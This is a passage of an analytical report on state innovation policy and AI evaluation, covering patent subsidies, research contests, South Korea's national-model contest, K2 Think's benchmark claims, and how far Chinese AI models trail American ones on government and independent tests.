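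These successes differ somewhat from car exports because a BYD buyer pays thousands of dollars, while downloading an open model is free. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its users may choose a model for its low price rather than its quality. Both figures show that people find Chinese models useful, but they are weaker evidence that those models lead at the technical frontier.

Scarce chips are a more serious problem for the comparison. A subsidised car company that failed mostly wasted money, and it probably didn't deprive BYD of batteries, because BYD makes its own. Chinese AI companies, however, depend on a limited supply of advanced chips. Schaefer points out that scattered small data centres compete for these chips with the large cloud companies, which could use them more efficiently. An idle data centre full of advanced chips can therefore hold back a leading developer.

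It is also unclear how much the rush contributed to the survivors' success. BYD was making cars more than a decade before the boom of 2015. Alibaba and Tencent were very large companies long before 2023, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing. Competition from weaker companies may have made all of them better, as Wang believes, but Wang doesn't compare them with what would have happened under a less wasteful policy. Choosing electric vehicles as the precedent is also selective, because the policy worked in that industry, and someone who chose the Wuhan chip plant instead would reach a much gloomier conclusion.

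The comparison with electric cars probably fits humanoid robots better than language models. Robots, like cars, need motors, batteries and many suppliers, and their makers can cut unit costs by producing more of them. But electric-car makers were selling to people who already bought cars, while humanoid robot makers still have to show that their machines can do enough useful work to justify the price.

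## Evidence from state programmes outside China

Almost all the evidence so far comes from China, so it can't show whether the distortions come from Chinese politics or would arise wherever a government rewards things that are easy to count. Programmes elsewhere suggest that a programme's design matters more than its country. Some American companies reportedly depend on repeat government research awards, and a university in Abu Dhabi announced a lead in mathematics that depended on how it averaged its test scores. But national AI policies in 42 countries led, on average, to fewer and more original patents, the reverse of what happened in China after 2006.

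### Fewer patents, but more original ones

Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, combined the OECD's database of national AI policies with about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. Typical policies fund university research, scholarships, shared computing power or networks of researchers, and some include ethical guidelines. None of the main instruments the paper lists pays per patent.

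Countries adopted their first AI policies in different years. A simple difference-in-differences comparison is unreliable in this case because it would use early adopters as a benchmark for later ones, even though the early policies might still be changing what inventors do. Liu and colleagues instead used a "stacked" design. For each country that adopted a policy, they separately compared its inventors with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. They followed inventors from five years before the policy to as many as eight years after it, measured each inventor against their own earlier record, and combined the comparisons.

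A fall in this design means a fall relative to the comparison group. Suppose inventors in one country file 10 patents a year before a policy and 12 after it, while inventors in a country without the policy go from 10 to 14. The estimated effect would be a fall of about 14%, although both groups filed more. In the actual data, patenting also rose in both groups.

Liu and colleagues call a patent novel if nobody filed a closely similar one in the same year. The table shows their estimates for all policies together and for policies that support two kinds of recipient.

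| Change after a policy, relative to the comparison countries | All policies | Support for research and education institutes | Support for firms with fewer than 10 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patents that are novel | +2.8 points | +3.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Number of patents | −9% | −13% | +10% |
| Number of patents, weighted by citations | −38% | −44% | +13% |

The 2.8-point rise compares with an average novel share of 26%. The number of novel patents also rose, by 3.4%, so the share did not rise only because inventors filed fewer ordinary patents. The fall in citations across all policies and the fall in novelty for small firms are statistically weaker than the other results.

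Simple inflation would have produced the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues also considered whether easy money had made inventors lazy, but lazy inventors would be more likely to file safe, minor improvements. Patents outside AI showed no clear change, so a general slump in invention is an unlikely explanation.

The results hold when Liu and colleagues leave out China, the United States or both. China could have distorted them because it belongs to the comparison group until its own first AI policy in 2016 or 2017. Subsidies were raising its patent count for much of that time, which could make inventors elsewhere seem to fall behind.

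The last column of the table is closer to the Chinese pattern, with more patents and less novelty. Citations rose too, so this isn't a clear case of inflation. But Liu and colleagues say China concentrates on funding companies directly, so part of the difference between China and the average country may come from who receives the money. The comparison is rough, since many national strategies support several kinds of recipient at once.

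### Does the investment pay off later?

Patent numbers and citations began to recover about three years after a policy. By the eighth year, inventors in countries with a policy had more patents among the most-cited 1% than inventors in the comparison countries, but still fewer patents overall. Liu and colleagues call this a J-curve, in which exploring a new field takes time to produce results.

The evidence for the end of the curve is thin. The data stop in 2019, so only countries whose first policy dates from 2011 can have a result for the eighth year. The United States is one of them, because Liu and colleagues count its 2011 National Robotics Initiative as its first AI policy. The eventual gain in major inventions may therefore reflect something particular to American research in the 2010s. China has only two or three years of data after its first policy.

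Part of the rise in novelty may also come from how the study measures it. If ten companies file nearly identical patents for face recognition, none of the ten counts as novel. If nine of them stop filing, the remaining patent counts as novel, although the invention hasn't changed. A fall in the number of patents can therefore by itself raise the share that counts as novel. Liu and colleagues found similar results when they compared each patent only with earlier ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

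Novel patents are at least riskier than other patents. They were slightly more likely to receive no citations and about twice as likely to be among the most-cited 0.1%.

None of this measures what AI systems can do. The study period ends three years before ChatGPT's release, and companies keep many of their best training methods secret. Liu and colleagues checked for secrecy using military AI patents and found no significant change after a policy, but that test would miss a company that stopped patenting for commercial reasons. The policy budgets also seem to leave out most of the money in China's guidance funds. Liu and colleagues put China's AI policy spending at an average of $2.64 billion a year, while the estimate of $184 billion for those funds implies far more per year.

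An analyst who relied on patent counts in the first few years after a policy would have concluded that it had failed. If the J-curve is real, the counts understated the capability that the policies were building in those years.

### When officials choose the topic

The US Air Force has run two kinds of research contest side by side, which makes it possible to test the effect of officials specifying the technology they want. Both belong to the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American government agencies pay small companies to develop new technology. In conventional contests, officials specify what they want. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added open contests, in which a company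 can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force could use.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that narrowly won a contest with those that narrowly lost it. If the cut-off is 80, for example, companies that score 79 and 81 are probably about equally good, so any large difference between them later is likely to come from the award.

Winning an open contest made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to win military contracts outside the small-business programme. Winning a conventional contest had neither effect, but Howell and colleagues reported in an early version of the study that it did make the company more likely to win further awards from that programme.

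Open contests also attract different companies, including younger ones, but the freedom to choose the project seems to matter apart from who applies. Howell and colleagues found that winning a conventional contest also encouraged innovation when the topic was less specific.

Critics have long complained about the programme's repeat awards. A Cato Institute brief describes their claims that established contractors win one award after another and depend on them for revenue, but produce little that the military can use. A company in this position has good reason to become good at writing proposals. Proposal writing and product development then compete for the same staff, as filing and research do in the multitask model.

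Under these conditions, the number of awards a company has won is a poor sign of its capability. Suppose two equally good AI companies enter a contest and one wins by a single point. The winner is then more likely to win later contests, and after five years it may have six awards while its rival has none. An outsider who ranked defence AI companies by awards would conclude that the winner was much more capable, even though its lead began with luck.

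Later venture capital and military contracts are better outcomes to track than further awards, but neither directly measures how well the technology works. Private investors may be copying the government's choice, as they seem to do in China. A military contract is stronger evidence because someone outside the research programme chose to pay for the product. The study also covers all kinds of technology, and results for AI alone could differ.

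### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea tests AI systems directly. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other developers can adapt. According to The Investor, the government wanted a fully domestic model that a Korean team had trained from scratch. Five teams entered, and each could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), 35 from expert judges and 25 from users.

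In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated two teams, one more than most people had expected. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that NC AI missed the minimum benchmark score and Naver Cloud failed the originality standard. Naver had reused some weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from a foreign model and then trained them further. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) explains that the dispute was over the encoder, which converts an input such as an image into a form the rest of the model can process.

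Naver said that it respected the government's judgement and would not enter again, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. But The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the evaluators had not taken Naver's explanation into account. The ministry also considered defining the "from scratch" rule more precisely for the next round, which suggests that the teams could reasonably have interpreted it differently.

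The reused encoder is little guide to what Naver's model can do, since a reused part may work as well as a new one or better. It matters much more for judging what South Korea could build if foreign suppliers cut it off. The list of winners does not separate these two issues, so Naver's absence from it is not evidence of a weak model.

The ministry then offered the empty place to a new team. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all said they weren't interested. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that many in the industry thought the benefits of another attempt were small compared with the risks. Losing a public national contest can damage a company's reputation even if its model is good, so the strongest companies may have the most reason to stay out.

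Motif Technology, a less prominent company, took the place and was eliminated in August. Its model scored highest among those of the four remaining teams on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and the judges praised its technical independence. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) explains that Motif lost because of its user scores.

| Category | Maximum points | Average score | Gap between first and last |
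|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Users had the fewest points to give but influenced the result most, because their scores differed most between teams. They included 49 people who use AI professionally and, for the first time, a panel of 185 members of the public. Experts gave all four teams similar marks, so their 35 points did little to separate the teams.

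Teams also earned some marks for things other than the quality of their models. The highest-rated points for Upstage, one of the three teams that advanced, included its link to a Korean web portal and its use of Korean chips. Both may be good for the country's AI industry, but a team can improve them without making its model more capable.

The outside index shows South Korea's position more clearly than the contest does. Motif scored 47, about 75% of the best American model's 63. The government's goal is 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, which it translated into a score above 57. The fact that three national teams passed a second round of testing does not show how far behind they were.

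The ministry published the comparison showing the gap and said it might concentrate its support on a single large model. Each of the three remaining teams is due to receive 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a rental cost of about 40 billion won per team. Combining the three budgets could produce a stronger model, but it would end the contest between Korean teams and leave foreign models as the only useful comparison.

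### How K2 Think came first

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a model built to reason through difficult problems. In its launch statement, the university called the release "a defining moment for AI in the UAE" and said that K2 Think led all open-source models in mathematics across four tests.

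The developers' own results support a narrower claim. Their technical report, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), shows that the model had the best score of any open model on only one of the four tests, Omni-MATH-HARD. At least one other open model beat it on each of the remaining three. It came first overall because the developers gave every question equal weight, and 173 of the 263 questions came from Omni-MATH-HARD.

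K2 Think was also tested with help from other models. Before K2 Think received each question, another language model wrote a plan for answering it. K2 Think then produced three answers, and an outside model chose the best one. The competing models were tested without this help. The developers also published K2 Think's scores without it, so readers can work out how much the help and the averaging changed the results.

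| Open model | Average with every question equal, as published | Average with every test equal |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with help | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| K2 Think without help | 63.6 | 71.8 |

With help, K2 Think falls from first to third when each test counts equally. Without help, it is behind the other three models, including Nvidia's model of the same size, on both averages. The figure for K2 Think alone in the middle column and all the figures in the last column are calculated from the developers' results.

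Researchers at ETH Zurich soon published a critique, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). They objected to the outside help and to the weak versions or settings of some competing models. They also found some of the test questions in the training data, which can let a model recall answers instead of working them out. The overlap with Omni-MATH-HARD is especially damaging because K2 Think's lead depended on that test.

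The technical report also misstates a competitor's score. In the text, K2 Think's 64.0 on a programming test is described as well above the 42.2 of OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B. But the report's table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.2 and gives the 42.2 to a different model.

The developers don't seem to have answered the critique directly, though they had described the outside help openly and measured its effect. At the launch, the university did not claim that K2 Think matched the strongest systems in every area, according to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025). But the download page, IFM's *K2 Think*, kept the original scores and labelled them "pass@1", which normally means one attempt at each question. Someone who downloaded the model and ran it alone should expect about 66% on one of the mathematics competitions, compared with the 74% on the page.

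The developers dealt with some of the objections in their next model. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) says that they removed test questions from the new training data, and reports results from Artificial Analysis alongside their own. The new version also uses the university's own base model. The first used one from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it would probably have failed South Korea's originality test.

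K2 Think is weak evidence about state targets, because there is no sign that anyone had promised the university money for reaching a particular score, and private companies also choose flattering comparisons. It is better evidence that a direct test can inflate a developer's apparent ability when the developer chooses the competitors, the settings and the averaging method.

### Which designs produce better signals?

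Open topics have the best evidence behind them, because the Air Force ran open and narrow contests at the same time and researchers could compare near-identical winners and losers. But a company that writes its own topic can call almost anything AI, so the number of "AI awards" outsiders see in an open programme may depend heavily on fashion, and what the winners go on to sell is a better measure.

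Outside judges make the most difference when they can assess quality and developers can't prepare for the exact test. The officials who gave Chinese companies tax breaks for patents were also outside judges, but they could only count the patents. *MathArena*, a benchmark from the critics of K2 Think, uses problems from new mathematics competitions as soon as they appear, before any model can have trained on them. Artificial Analysis gave a clearer view of the Korean models partly because the contest did not depend on its index. If the ministry allocated chips based on that index, teams would have a reason to train for it, which would make it less informative.

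When a programme rewards use, that use is most informative if the users are spending their own money and could have chosen a competitor. A military unit that buys a product from its own budget has to give up something else, while a member of a user panel gives up nothing and may prefer a pleasant interface to a stronger model. Free computing vouchers have a similar weakness.

The evidence on tolerance of failure is more mixed. South Korea's second-chance round suggests that public elimination can drive good companies away, and the buyback clauses in Chinese venture deals give founders a reason to avoid long projects. But American research grants don't clearly show that accepting failure helps. Liu and colleagues found that government-funded AI patents in the United States were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than other American AI patents. The funded patents were also less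 likely to go uncited, but only about half as likely to be among the most-cited 1%. They therefore failed less often than other patents, though Liu and colleagues see the results as support for governments that accept failure. The agencies seem to have chosen unusual projects that were fairly safe, so the number of breakthroughs they funded would be a poor guide to what bolder funding could achieve.

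## What direct tests of AI models show

In 2026, government testers and the research group Epoch AI put the best Chinese AI models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Developers' own results and some popular rankings make the gap look much smaller. Chinese models' scores drop when testers switch to an unpublished programming test, but several American models' scores drop about as much, so subsidies aren't needed to explain the drop.

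### Why a test score is harder to inflate

A city that pays for patents gets more of them even if invention doesn't increase, but money can raise a model's test score only by changing the model or the test conditions.

Outsiders can also repeat the test, because leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores before relying on its own results.

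Scores can still mislead, most obviously when a model has seen the test questions in training. A model that would solve 60% of a test if it had seen none of the questions scores 68% if a fifth of them were in its training data and it recalls all of those answers. Researchers found this kind of overlap in K2 Think, a model from Abu Dhabi.

Developers can also tune a model to a particular ranking. Arena, one of the best known, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer, so a model can gain by being more pleasant or better formatted. A developer who enters many versions also benefits from luck. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will score about 15 points too high.

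Test conditions also affect scores. A model usually does better with more computing time, more attempts or a better prompt. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. All five models in its comparison scored between 95% and 100% on those tests, so the prompt could affect scores more than the choice of model.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

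The figure that reached the widest audience comes from Arena, where Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

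Other measures give the gap in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) combines its own tests in five fields, from mathematics to computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's position on two indexes the day after its launch.

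Two more recent results come from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which quotes the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, and UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Measure | Chinese model or period | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight against closed models | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
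| CAISI's overall capability estimate | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, estimated by scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated by scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | About 3% |
| UK AISI's newer hacking tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | About 4 months |

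The third row compares models by whether their weights are public, not by country. It is still a fair guide to China, because the best Chinese open-weight models have outperformed the best American ones since late 2024, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).

In the newest result, shown in the last row, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. UK AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while both sides have improved.

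### Why the measures disagree

A percentage lead in ratings isn't interchangeable with a lead in months. Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The top models have ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that preference unchanged but shrink the percentage lead to 1.6%.

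A small percentage gap near the top of a scale can also mean a large difference in performance. If one model scores 97% and another 94%, they are only three percentage points apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 9% in May, 6% in July and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The July figure is from The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily does not say which test the percentages come from, so it is hard to know how large a change in ability the fall represents.

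CAISI's scale is easier to interpret. CAISI models AI systems as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a system solves a task is p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the system's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

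The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the scale. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a lag of about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months on Epoch's. Agent work and short programming problems, which are among K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results instead of assigning weights by hand. Epoch also had early results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

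The gap is larger still in computer security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models could get in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 never did. An analyst could therefore cite tests of K3 from the same month as evidence of either near-parity or a wide American lead.

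A lag in months measures how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now, which may differ from the time the Chinese developer needs to catch up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind in the first part of 2026, and 8 points behind on its index. It also found that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month lag and the 8-point gap can both be right if American developers had just made unusually fast progress.

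The gap has also narrowed unevenly. Epoch's data, as charted in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, show the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rising to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP later put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5. The trend therefore depends on the starting date, since the gap is much smaller than it was in 2023 but slightly wider than in January 2025.

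All these measures also leave out models that nobody outside the company can test. scaling01 thinks American developers were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of the models' hacking and weapons-related abilities. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited release in April. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release models, comparisons by release date will understate the American lead.

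### When the developer chooses the tests

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind. The difference seems to come mainly from which tests each side used, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one of the best-known science benchmarks.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. V4 Pro almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on several public tests, including graduate-level science questions (90% against 91%). It was well behind on two tests that developers could not easily have prepared for. It scored 46% against 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test.

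Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. As scaling01 points out, the list had no computer security tests and little serious mathematics, two areas where outside testers soon found K3 well behind.

A developer can make its model appear to lead by choosing which scores to publish. If two equally good models each win 35 of 70 tests, either developer can publish only the 35 its model won and appear to be ahead on everything, even though anyone who checks the published scores will find them correct.

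Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding when it came out, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

American companies have the same incentive to choose tests that make their models look good. The test results a developer in any country chooses to publish are therefore better evidence of what its model does well than of how it ranks overall.

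### Do scores fall on unpublished tests?

If developers have trained on public test questions or tuned their models to them, the models should score lower on unpublished questions. CAISI's two programming tests offer a rough check. SWE-Bench Verified, which has been public for years, tests whether models can fix real faults in well-known open-source software. CAISI has kept the other test, PortBench, private. It tests whether models can rewrite a program in another language.

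The last column below, calculated from CAISI's scores, uses odds because a weaker model will lose more percentage points than a stronger one if the second test is simply harder. The column is approximate because PortBench measures the share of checks a program passes rather than the share of tasks a model solves.

| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Drop in points | Odds fall by a factor of |
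|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% | 34 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 32 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% | 30 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% | 26 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 19 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% | 3 | 1.2 |

Both Chinese models score much lower on the private test than on the public one, but so do two of the five American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro score almost the same as each other on both tests. Opus 4.8, an American flagship, has the largest drop when measured in odds.

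The estimate of how much Chinese models' scores are inflated depends on which American model they are compared with. Comparison with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.4 mini suggests little or no inflation. If V4 Pro's odds had fallen only as much as GPT-5.5's, it would have scored about 70% on PortBench instead of 44%, which suggests inflation of about 26 points.

The fall isn't a reliable measure of inflation, because the two tests require different skills. Rewriting a whole program takes longer than fixing one fault, and the strongest American models may really be better at long tasks. A new set of questions of the same type and difficulty as the old ones would show whether the fall came from memorised answers or from a harder test. The new competition problems in MathArena are closer to this than PortBench is.

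A broader comparison, *How far behind are open models*, used separate sets of public and private benchmarks. The public ones understated the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two, but both sets showed the same trend over time. Public tests can therefore still help an analyst judge whether the gap is growing, even if they understate its size.

Even that factor of two may be too high. People who don't want to send private questions to a Chinese developer's servers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself.

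Chinese models also do well on some tests that few developers are likely to have targeted. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on nearly 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports. Opus 4.6 came first with 88.4%, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came third and Z.ai's GLM 5 fourth. If the two Chinese models' general scores came mostly from practising famous benchmarks, they should have done much worse on this test.

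Spörer also found that political content filters led Chinese models to refuse legitimate financial questions in 0.08% of attempts, partly depending on which service hosted the model. Refusals that rare barely affect a score, but on a test about Chinese politics or history, the filters could make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

### Are the government testers neutral?

CAISI has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as key to efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its evaluations have repeatedly found that a new model is the best from China but still behind the United States, as they did for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

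Its results are still more credible than most developers' own. It fixed its list of tests in advance, published a table of scores that includes ties and Chinese wins, and used the settings each Chinese developer recommended. The British institute, which is backed by a different government, found a similar or slightly smaller gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier on the British institute's short hacking tasks, but did worse than a model released seven months earlier on its longest simulated attack.

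Some of the testers' choices probably make Chinese models look weaker than they are. UK AISI says its setup likely underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which most hurts models that need many steps to reach an answer. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' for all models.

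Small differences in scores are unreliable, even in official reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser-attack test in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 and 24.4% in the joint report two weeks later. That 3-point change is not trivial compared with Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint report, which was about 8 points. The 44-point gap between K3 and the leading American models is far too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

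### Commercial pressure and state pressure

Developers everywhere want high benchmark scores because customers and investors look at them. *The ATOM Report* argues that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption among open models, because users can switch easily and tend to pick the best. A few extra points on a well-known benchmark are therefore very valuable to a developer.

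Z.ai shows how much can be at stake. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by mid-July, when it was also planning to list in Shanghai. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so investors were paying more than 600 times annual sales. They were betting on growth, and model rankings are among the few signs of it they can check every month.

Some governments outside China reward AI test scores, as South Korea does in its contest for a national model. China's national scoring system for guidance funds gives no points for a model's benchmark results, but it doesn't determine what individual cities may pay for.

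State pressure could also affect benchmarks indirectly. A founder facing a buyback clause tied to the company's valuation has a strong reason to want a high benchmark ranking before the next funding round. If the investor is a state-backed fund, the deadline for achieving that ranking would come partly from local officials.

The test results don't suggest that this indirect route matters much for the leading models. DeepSeek had little need of guidance funds because a hedge fund backs it, yet V4 Pro's score drops about as much on the private test as the score of Z.ai's model. The score of GPT-5.4 mini, an American company's model, drops just as much. Ordinary competition is enough to explain the pattern. State pressure may be stronger among weaker developers that depend on local funds, but testers rarely evaluate their models.

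A subsidy for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) or for each registered model would be easier to exploit than one for benchmark rank, because a developer can enlarge a model without improving it or register several versions of the same one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scaling01 argues that this makes some of its wins over smaller American models less impressive. K3's size is evidence that Moonshot could train and run a very large model, but finding out how good the model is still requires testing.

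### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models, using a large one to train a smaller, cheaper one. The dispute is over whether Chinese developers have done it with American models on a large scale without permission.

Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies used roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to SCSP's summary of the company's disclosures from February and June 2026.

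| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

The alleged targets include reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Outsiders have not verified Anthropic's counts, which cover different periods for different companies, and Anthropic competes with all four companies. SCSP notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about supplying GPUs, but this doesn't settle whether Alibaba was behind the Claude accounts.

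Distillation plausibly explains only part of Chinese progress. DeepSeek has by far the fewest alleged exchanges with Claude, about one for every 190 attributed to Alibaba, yet in spring 2026 its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. If copying Claude were the main source of ability, DeepSeek should have ranked nearer the bottom. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek could have used other American models or accounts that Anthropic did not detect, and a small number of well-chosen exchanges may improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

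Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have also risen faster than American developers' scores since the autumn of 2025. Distillation is one possible cause, according to scaling01, but Chinese developers may also have gained because following a known path is easier than finding a new one, or because they tuned their models to the skills the index measures. SCSP, which treats distillation as a serious threat, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark data can't separate those advances from the effects of distillation.

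How a Chinese model gained its abilities hardly matters when judging what it can do today. A model that learned to write software from Claude's answers can still write software, and a company or army that downloads the weights will have that ability permanently. A high score from distillation therefore doesn't inflate apparent capability the way a trivial patent does.

Distillation matters much more for judging what China could build alone. If Chinese developers depend on new answers from American models, they could follow the frontier closely but would struggle to pass it, and losing access would slow them down. The reused encoder in Naver's Korean model raised the same issue.

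The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at programming. American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, so Kimi K3 would have had fewer answers to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results three months later show that a Chinese developer could close much of that gap quickly, but they don't show how.

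A cut in access could provide a better test. If American companies succeed in blocking the fraudulent accounts, developers that relied on them should fall further behind, and those that didn't should keep pace. But the result would be hard to interpret because chip restrictions are tightening at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and attributes this to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Any of the three could explain a wider gap in 2027. Comparing companies would help more than comparing countries, because if a developer with plenty of chips still fell behind after losing access to Claude, that would be much stronger evidence of dependence.

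## How forecasts of Chinese AI compared with outcomes

Forecasters have misjudged Chinese AI in both directions since 2017. Early forecasts were that China would catch up by 2020, while a prominent estimate in 2024 put it two or three years behind when the gap was closer to seven months. Outsiders also relied on lists that omitted real capability in two cases, one involving supercomputers and the other DeepSeek.

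### Six forecasts

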